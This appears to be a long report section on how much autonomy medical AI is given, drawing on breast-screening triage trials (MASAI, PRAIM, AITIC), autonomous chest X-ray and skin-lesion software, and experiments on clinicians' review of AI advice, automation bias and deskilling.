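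Most scales also assign a level without considering whether the human check has any effect, a weakness they share with the Cures Act exemption. A renewal program stays at level 5 of the 1978 scale even if physicians approve everything unread. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies the same problem in European device law, which uses the manufacturer's intended purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives it. Safavi-Naini and colleagues add that the screen design and the way software expresses confidence can shift authority to the AI, regardless of its label.

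Hospitals could measure how often clinicians change the AI's proposals, but if physicians accept 99% of renewals, they may be inattentive, or the AI may be right 99% of the time. Telling the two apart requires cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. Several experiments since 2023 have used such cases to test clinicians' final say.

Finally, a level does not measure how much harm an error can do. Festor and colleagues compare a robot that mows a lawn badly with a car that leaves its lane. The sepsis alert ranks low on almost every scale in the table, yet sepsis can kill within hours. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* describes alerts designed to detect sepsis 12 to 48 hours sooner than traditional methods, and reports serious doubts about how well they work outside the hospitals that developed them. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues found that one widely used model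 missed about two-thirds of the sepsis patients at a Michigan hospital system. LumineticsCore, the eye-screening system, ranks much higher on most of the scales, but a later screening can usually catch a case it misses. A regulator that decided how closely to examine systems by level alone would examine LumineticsCore more closely than the sepsis alert.

### Why payers and regulators still want categories

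The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* defends categories on practical grounds, arguing that stable terms help physicians know how much oversight software needs, let insurers match payment to what the software does, and help regulators write lasting policy. The panel had one AI code in 2021 and has since accepted 43, in fields including cardiology and insulin dosing. An insurer deciding whether to pay a physician for interpreting a retinal image would find a four-part description of the software's autonomy no more useful than the word "autonomous".

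Simple categories are also easier to apply consistently. When two Macquarie researchers independently sorted the 49 devices, they agreed almost perfectly on the three levels (0.97, where 1 is complete agreement) but less well on which stage of the decision each device automated (0.70). Consistency is an advantage in law because companies need to predict how an official will classify a product. This may be one reason the Cicero Institute, a think tank, wrote autonomy levels into its model bill for licensing AI.

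This reply justifies having categories, but a category that works for billing may be a poor guide to safety. European device rules already grade decision software by the harm an error could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, class IIb if an error could cause serious deterioration, and class III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* pairs a few levels of autonomy with a few levels of harm. This approach would keep the number of categories manageable and account for harm, the most dangerous omission, but it would not show whether the clinicians were paying attention.

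### The levels practitioners report

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, install or use health care AI. They asked about "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps towards a goal. Developers tended to define it by planning and tool use, while people closer to patients often meant a fixed workflow with concrete steps. One participant would not call most current products agentic, because they do only one task.

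The participants agreed much more about current systems. Nearly all said that a person had to oversee them, and one researcher called them "0% autonomous." They considered AI workable mainly for drafting notes, handling insurance approvals and billing, and suggesting diagnoses for a clinician to confirm. One participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. It cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. On the agent scale, most of these uses are at A0 or A1, however they are advertised.

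Clinics had been using LumineticsCore for years, so Aránguiz Dias and colleagues' conclusion that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings is too broad. Their interview participants were probably thinking of newer systems built on language models, and few were practising clinicians who used AI with patients. The interviews ended in December 2025, a month before Utah's prescription pilot began, though physicians reviewed every renewal at first in that pilot too.

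## 2022 to 2026: screening services that let AI settle some cases

Many European breast screening services have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one scan in a hundred shows cancer. Since 2021, several have tried software that picks out the scans least likely to show cancer, so radiologists can spend less time on them. In the largest mammography trials, at least one radiologist still read each scan. For chest X-rays and suspected skin cancer, companies now sell software that can clear a patient without a clinician looking at the image.

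### From a score to a decision

The software gives each scan a score for how suspicious it looks. The service sets a threshold, and scans that score below it get one reader instead of two, or none. The rest go to radiologists in the usual way. Some systems add a second, higher threshold as a safety net. If a radiologist calls a scan normal but its score is above that threshold, the software marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again.

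Developers choose the thresholds by running the software on old scans from women whose later health they know. Raising the lower threshold saves radiologists more time, but the software also clears more scans from women with cancer. Where to set it is a policy decision, and the developer often makes it before a hospital buys the software.

*Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes an early Swedish simulation that applied two thresholds to AI software's scores for old mammograms from 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 healthy women. In the simulation, no radiologist read scans with low scores, and women with high scores got extra assessment even if two radiologists had found nothing. The results suggested that the software could halve the radiologists' work.

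Splitting the work between software and radiologists can improve accuracy even when the software is less accurate than the average radiologist. In a German test on past scans, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist. When the software settled only the scans it rated clearly normal and provided a safety net for the rest, the combination reached 89.8% and 94.4%. Because the test used past scans, it could not show how radiologists would behave once they knew the software's assessment.

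### What one cleared cancer costs

Suppose a service screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer. AI clears 5,000 of the scans, including those of 2 women with cancer, and no radiologist looks at any of the 5,000.

The AI cleared 2 of the 60 women who had cancer, or 3.3%. This figure is more informative than the share of cleared women who were healthy, 99.96%, because cancer is so rare that 99.4% of 5,000 women picked at random would also have been healthy.

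The AI may have delayed fewer than two diagnoses, because radiologists might have missed one or both cancers too. In a large Swedish trial, pairs of radiologists working without AI found about 74% of cancers. At that rate, the expected number of extra missed cancers would be about 1.5 (2 × 0.74). The true figure is probably lower, because cancers that AI rates as very unlikely are often faint, though AI can also miss something a person would find obvious.

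The radiologists still have 5,000 scans to read, containing 58 cancers. If more time raised the share they found from 74% to 78%, they would catch about two more, enough to offset even the worst case. But the women who benefited would be different from those whose cancers the AI missed, who might reasonably object that nobody had looked at their scans.

### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest evidence on AI in breast screening because it assigned women at random. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in the southwest of the country. Their invitations described the study, and they could opt out. After each woman had her mammogram, a computer assigned the images to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists.

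*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which a software score determined how many radiologists read each scan. The software, Transpara, scored scans from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In earlier studies with the same software, scans that scored 10 had contained 87–90% of the cancers that screening detected. Radiologists could see every score. For scans that scored 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after a first look without them. Under the trial's rules, radiologists were to call back women whose scans ranked in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

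A radiologist therefore read every scan and decided whether to call the woman back. The AI decided whether a second radiologist would read it too, and about nine in ten women had only one reader. In the trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read scans alone.

In the first 80,033 women, this rule cut readings by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345. Across the whole trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. False alarms did not rise significantly.

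Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused harm. In the early analysis, radiologists with AI found 60 in situ cancers, compared with 38 in the other group. These cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some never do. Because detection alone does not show a benefit, the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screen. A screening programme that finds dangerous cancers early should have fewer interval cancers.

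*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the trial's interval cancer rates, which were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

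Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", citing 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* noted that this difference was not statistically significant, though the increase in sensitivity was. The MASAI trial is good evidence that a service with experienced radiologists can drop the second reader for most scans, but it did not test dropping the first. All the scans were read at one unit and came from one make of mammography machine.

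RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that Denmark's Capital Region, which did not wait for the trial, has used AI since November 2021 to decide whether one or two readers examine each mammogram. Cancer detection there rose by about one case per 1,000 women and recalls fell by 20.5%, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, a 2026 study known as GEMINI.

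### PRAIM

Germany's PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but was not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Some of its authors worked for Vara, which makes the software.

Vara's software used one model to label scans "normal" and another for the safety net. The developers set the thresholds on past German scans so that the first model would label about 60% of scans "normal" and the second would flag about 1.5%. Two radiologists still read each scan, and each could choose whether to use the AI for that scan. A scan belonged to the study's AI group if at least one of them did.

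After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group. Recall rates were about the same. The safety net interrupted radiologists 2,233 times. They changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

Radiologists could see the "normal" labels in the worklist, and some used the AI viewer for scans with that label, then switched back to their old software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to adjust their analysis. The adjusted result held up under several checks, but it depends on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's does not.

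In PRAIM, the AI labelled 262,055 scans normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them. At that rate, radiologists would have found just under one cancer among the 5,000 cleared scans in the worked example. To find those 45 cancers, radiologists called back 3,067 women whose scans the AI had labelled normal, so about 67 healthy women had further tests for each cancer found.

The 45 cancers that radiologists found in "normal" scans may be an undercount, since the label could have made them less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on labelled scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no label or alert. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 "normal" scans, while those in the other group found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, so the difference is only weak evidence of automation bias.

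Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" scans. The AI group's lead in detection would have shrunk from 17.6% to 16.7%, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower than the other group's, instead of 2.5% lower. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from AI support on the other scans, and leaving the "normal" ones unread would have saved over half of the reading while finding slightly fewer cancers. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study.

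### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

A Spanish trial called AITIC tested that arrangement. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography* describes how a unit in Córdoba assessed the scans of 31,301 women in two ways in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, Transpara labelled any scan scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a human reading it, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

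The AI process cleared 19,917 scans, which cut the reading by 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard process. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, more than the trial's preset limit allowed.

The standard process found cancers in eleven of the cleared scans, which is nearly three for every 5,000 cleared and about three times the PRAIM figure. One possible reason is that the Córdoba radiologists doing the standard reading had no AI label to reassure them. The AI process found 54 cancers that the standard process missed, more than making up for those eleven, but these were among the scans that radiologists did read. A service could get that benefit by giving radiologists AI support on every scan and clearing none, but they would have many more scans to read.

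A human read every woman's scan in the trial, because the standard process covered everyone. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers called for studies of the legal and safety questions that would arise if a service left low-risk scans unread by humans. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past scans, which estimated that AI triage could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

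Britain is moving more cautiously. In November 2026 it began EDITH, a trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening that will cover nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*). At least one radiologist will read every scan. If the trial succeeds, some scans may need only one reader, which is roughly what the Danish service has done since 2021.

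### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes final reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it is highly confident that they show nothing abnormal. Radiologists report all the others. Oxipit first runs the software on a hospital's past X-rays, then has radiologists check its reports for a time before it works alone. Each report it then writes is an AI decision without case review.

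In a study published in 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues independently tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and all but one of the 617 with critical findings. Radiologists had originally reported an abnormality in only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, who may leave out trivial findings because the physician who ordered the X-ray does not need them.

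ChestLink achieved this by clearing few X-rays. It cleared 7.8% of all the X-rays, or 120 of the 429 that were normal. Most of the patients had abnormal X-rays, so the software would probably save more work in a general practice, where more X-rays are normal.

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary, argues against autonomous medical AI and for AI that works as a clinician's teammate. It rejects autonomy for complex diagnoses and treatment decisions but accepts it for low-risk, high-volume sorting, with ChestLink as its example. It reports that ChestLink has 99.9% sensitivity and clears 36.4% of normal cases, figures more favorable than those in the Danish study it cites.

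### DERM and suspected skin cancer

British general practitioners urgently refer very many people with suspicious moles and other skin lesions, and most turn out not to have cancer. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, sorts these patients using photographs that a health worker takes through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. The software classes each lesion as one of several conditions, from melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, to harmless growths. A service can then discharge patients whose lesions it classes as harmless and send the others to a dermatologist. Some NHS services have had a dermatologist also check the harmless results, which makes the discharge a human-approved AI decision.

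In 2025, DERM received European certification for autonomous use as a class III device, the highest risk class. That May, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, recommended it for adults on the urgent skin cancer pathway for three years while the NHS gathers more evidence. NICE thought DERM could roughly halve the number of these patients who need to see a dermatologist. It also wanted better evidence on how DERM compares with dermatologists who assess photographs remotely, and on how well it works for people with black or brown skin, few of whom were in the studies.

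Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, which uses DERM, has described it as 99.9% accurate at ruling out melanoma. This figure has the same weakness as the 99.96% in the worked example. If 2% of referred patients have melanoma, a service that discharged everyone without an examination would be right 98% of the time. The share of melanomas that DERM wrongly clears would be more useful, but it is hard to measure because patients with harmless results do not usually have a biopsy. A missed melanoma may be discovered only when the patient returns or appears in a cancer registry.

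A wrong discharge is also harder to correct here than in eye or breast screening. Those programmes invite people back after a fixed interval, and the FDA relied on later screening when it accepted IDx-DR. A patient whose mole DERM has cleared has no next appointment, so correcting a mistake depends largely on the patient noticing a change and on the advice they received about when to come back.

### Delegating by context as well as confidence

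A confidence score reflects only what the software detects in the image. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* argues that a service should also consider the patient's history, how serious a mistake would be, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians. Each case would then go to the AI alone, a clinician alone, or a clinician who sees the AI's result.

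The paper uses COBIx, an AI tool for bowel biopsies, as an example. Several of the paper's authors have ties to the company that makes it. The tool first rejects blurred slides and samples from the wrong part of the gut and sends them to a pathologist. It then classes the rest as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. A pathologist sees every abnormal biopsy, however confident the AI is, because the diagnosis might be cancer.

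The AI may issue a report alone only if it is confident that the slide is normal and the bowel also looked normal on camera to the doctor who took the biopsy. If the bowel looked abnormal, the two findings conflict and a pathologist reviews the slide. A pathologist also reviews all slides from patients who have had a transplant, because the AI has not learned to recognize a rare complication of transplants.

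This is clearly better than relying on confidence alone, because it uses evidence that does not come from the AI. Neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers, so the proposal also requires calibration, which means checking that results scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. A similar rule for mammograms might send any woman who reports a lump to a radiologist, whatever her scan's score. MASAI's radiologists already called back women with lumps when the mammogram could not safely rule out cancer. But each rule needs reliable information about the patient, and a referral form may omit the transplant or the lump.

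The paper acknowledges two further drawbacks. Clinicians deal with normal cases quickly, so if AI takes 40% of cases, it saves them much less than 40% of their time. Trainees would also lose the easy cases that teach them what normal looks like, and specialists who see only difficult cases may overestimate how common disease is.

### When the software meets a different hospital

The most serious objection to letting AI settle cases is that a threshold chosen in one place may be wrong in another. Clarisse de Vries and colleagues reported in 2023 that a commercial mammography AI, run on past scans from a British screening service with a threshold set in advance, would have recalled 48% of women. The service itself had recalled 5%. Resetting the threshold for the site lowered the AI's figure to 13%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the AI's recalls, even though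 the women had not changed.

That error would have been obvious within days. A shift towards clearing too many scans would be harder to notice and more dangerous. This may have happened in AITIC. Tomosynthesis scans, which build up a layered image of the breast, made up fewer than half of the scans but contained 9 of the 11 cancers that the AI cleared.

Supporters of these systems reply that services can test the software on local scans before using it and monitor it afterwards. In PRAIM, Vara monitored the AI's output during the study. If the share of scans labelled normal jumps from 57% to 70% in a week, something has probably gone wrong, and the service can return to human reading while it investigates.

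Monitoring of this kind detects changes in how many scans AI clears, but it may not detect changes in which ones. Having radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared scans is unlikely to reveal such a change. In the worked example, a 5% sample is 250 scans, which would contain 0.1 cancers on average. Even if the AI became three times worse, most samples would contain no cancer. Counting interval cancers is more reliable but slower. It took MASAI two years of follow-up, while Vara replaced its AI models three times in the 20 months of PRAIM. A faster check is to test each new version on a stored set of the service's own scans, including many known cancers, before it clears any patients, and to repeat the test with fresh scans whenever the hospital changes its machines.

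## 2023 to 2026: experiments on whether a clinician's final say improves decisions

Most of the rules described so far rest on the assumption that a clinician who sees the AI's answer will decide better than the clinician or the AI would alone. Since 2023, researchers have tested that assumption in experiments and in working clinics. AI has usually improved people's decisions. But in experiments that also measured the AI alone, people using it did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

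### The arithmetic of review

Suppose AI proposes a decision and a clinician may change it. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that the clinician wrongly overturns. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

If an AI decides 1,000 prescription renewals and is right 95% of the time, it gets 950 right and 50 wrong. A clinician who corrects half of the errors fixes 25 decisions, but if the same clinician also overturns 4% of the right answers, 38 correct decisions become wrong. In that case, the clinician's review slightly lowers accuracy, from 95% to 93.7%.

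Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than ao, so c/o must exceed a/(1 − a). This threshold rises with the AI's accuracy, which makes a better AI harder for a reviewer to improve on. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the clinician must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 75% of the time, the ratio must exceed only 3, and the clinician in the example would raise accuracy from 75% to 84.5%.

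The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. Stopping a renewal for someone with failing kidneys matters more than ordering an unnecessary blood test. In the example, review does more good than harm if the errors the clinician catches are, on average, more than about one and a half times as harmful as the ones the clinician introduces (38 ÷ 25). If a clinician approves everything unread, *c* and *o* are both zero, and the accuracy is the same as the AI's alone.

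### The first experiments

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each finding. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for a correct answer, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

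By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, according to the August 2026 revision by Agarwal and colleagues. Showing the radiologists the AI's probabilities moved their answers towards the AI's but did not make those answers more accurate on average. Giving them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's probabilities improved decisions when the AI was confident that a problem was absent and worsened them when it was unsure.

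Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to double counting. The radiologists and the AI looked at the same X-rays, so their opinions overlapped, but the radiologists combined them as if they were independent. As an invented example, suppose one patient in ten has a certain problem, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 40%. The AI's estimate adds almost nothing, because it is based on the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the AI's 40% as new evidence would raise their own estimate to 80%.

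The radiologists also gave the AI's opinion only about a quarter of the weight they should have. If this had been their only error, they would still have done better with AI than without it. Combined with double counting, it cancelled out the benefit.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

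That 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts while the physicians had to write their own. Clinicians had also selected and summarized the facts of each case, which is a large part of diagnosis. Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician. It is still unknown why the physicians gained so little. They may have prompted GPT-4 badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

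A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, had a better result. In it, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

The results of single trials like these depend heavily on the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a small gap. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI when the AI was better. The review formula suggests this pattern, since a weak AI leaves people many errors to correct and fewer right answers to wrongly change.

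### Trials since 2025

*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, tested a fix for the problem Goh and colleagues had found. The researchers customized GPT-4 to assess each case itself, compare its assessment with the clinician's, and summarize where the two agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90%, not significantly different from either group that used it. The new design brought clinicians close to the AI's level, but there is no sign that they improved on it.

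Physicians in Pakistan gained much more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomized trial of 60 physicians, all trained in the use and limitations of language models. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a seminar abstract, reports an improvement of 27.5 percentage points and attributes it to the training. Both groups had the training and only one had the language model, so the trial cannot show that the training caused the improvement. Training is still a plausible reason why these physicians gained more than Goh's.

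*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the broadest recent evidence, used AI agents to find and pool experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 results that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Almost none of these experiments were in the 2024 analysis, so the old pattern has appeared again with newer technology.

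The experiments behind these averages had very different results, and most of their tasks provide little direct evidence about medicine. The researchers also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work, so the agents may have misread some papers. But the medical trials also found that AI helps clinicians, and they have not yet shown that clinicians reliably improve the accuracy of a stronger AI.

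Nearly all of the medical trials described here used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. If a newer model is right more often, the formula sets a higher standard for the clinician who reviews it. But clinicians have also had more practice with chatbots since then. It is therefore uncertain how a physician using a late-2026 model compares with that model alone, though the formula does not favour the physician.

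### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias reduces *c*, the share of errors that a reviewer corrects. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and gave them suggestions presented as AI output, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

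*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial enrolled 44 physicians, according to DecenTrialz's registry page *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, and required earlier hands-on practice in prompting language models and evaluating their output. One group received correct advice from a language model, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians in both groups could ignore the advice. The errors still lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points, despite the physicians' training.

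KAUST describes that drop as relative to physicians without AI, but the comparison group had error-free AI advice. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice misled physicians. It doesn't show whether they would have done better without AI. A simulation with 223 health professionals did measure performance without AI. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review adds that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, which is often when checking would be most useful.

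The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians can catch errors by reviewing the AI's reasoning, as the Cures Act exemption expects. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians answered each case, then saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was misleading, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations. Both findings could be true, because an explanation that makes people more willing to accept AI will help on average if the AI is usually right, but hurt when it is wrong.

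A trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences is testing warnings instead of explanations. According to DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial's 50 planned participants will use ChatGPT-5.1. The intervention tells physicians how accurate the model generally is and adds a colour-coded confidence signal to each case. The trial was still recruiting in March 2026. The intervention's success will depend on whether the signal shows low confidence when the model is wrong.

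### Loss of skill

A clinician who rarely does a task unaided may become worse at it, and so worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known evidence of this in 2025. They studied four Polish colonoscopy centres that had begun using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible polyps. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

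Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months afterwards. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

The study was observational, however, and something else may have changed at the same time. For example, the patients may have been at lower risk, or the doctors busier. One result suggests that other factors did play a part to some extent. Examinations done with AI in the later period had a detection rate of about 25%, still below the rate before AI was introduced. Similar software has generally raised detection in randomized trials, so if loss of skill were the only cause of the decline, AI should probably have brought the rate back to at least its old level.

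Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors may instead have paid less attention when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not for a year, then test both groups without it.

### Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell is advice that the clinician may open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before going on but may still reject its advice, so these decisions are AI-informed.

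*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to about half the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians from several countries then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that raters found a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and a treatment error in about 49% with it and 57% without it. Errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32%.

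OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the notes, so clinicians could look better because the software had prompted them to write more. Two raters judging the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

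A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), was designed to determine whether patients benefited. It randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

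The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors might barely change these outcomes. Individual patients can still benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a Penda clinician credited the tool with helping her catch a child's heart problem she would otherwise have missed.

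As in the first study, the notes improved, and experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate. The use of antibiotics for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure did not change.

The trial also shows how clinicians used their final say. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195 alerts, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. Even if those 232 included all 82 of the less good alerts, clinicians did not follow at least 150 good ones. By the experts' ratings, clinicians would therefore have been right more often if they had followed every alert. However, the experts judged from the records, and some clinicians may have known something about the patient that they had not recorded.

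### Pulmonary embolism scans

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in an American hospital system as it introduced AI software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% when it did not. They rejected 30% of its flags at first, but only 12% by the second year.

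The change in acceptance rate may reflect well-placed trust or less careful checking. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Patients' death rate did not change, which is reassuring but would not reveal a modest rise in missed clots. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none, so the review patients received differed considerably depending on who was working, even with the same software.

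### Designs that help

One popular remedy is to have clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In theory, someone who has already examined the case is less likely to adopt a wrong answer unthinkingly. MASAI's radiologists looked at each mammogram before they saw the software's marks. The direct evidence for this remedy is weaker than its popularity suggests. Clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* did about as well whether they gave their opinion before or after seeing the AI's, and the physicians in the study of rare blood diseases answered first but often failed to improve when the model's output was misleading.

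Committing first also makes *c* and *o* measurable. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses seven clinical studies that used this order because it shows how each clinician's answer changed after they saw the AI's. A hospital could test its own reviewers the same way, on cases with known answers, to learn whether they correct more errors than they create.

Limiting alerts to likely errors has better support. An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only when a clinician asked, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The later version checked every visit but interrupted only for serious problems. In visits that triggered a red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors fell by 31.5%, about twice the overall reduction. The safety net in Germany's mammography study also limited alerts to likely errors, in scans that a radiologist had called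 normal.

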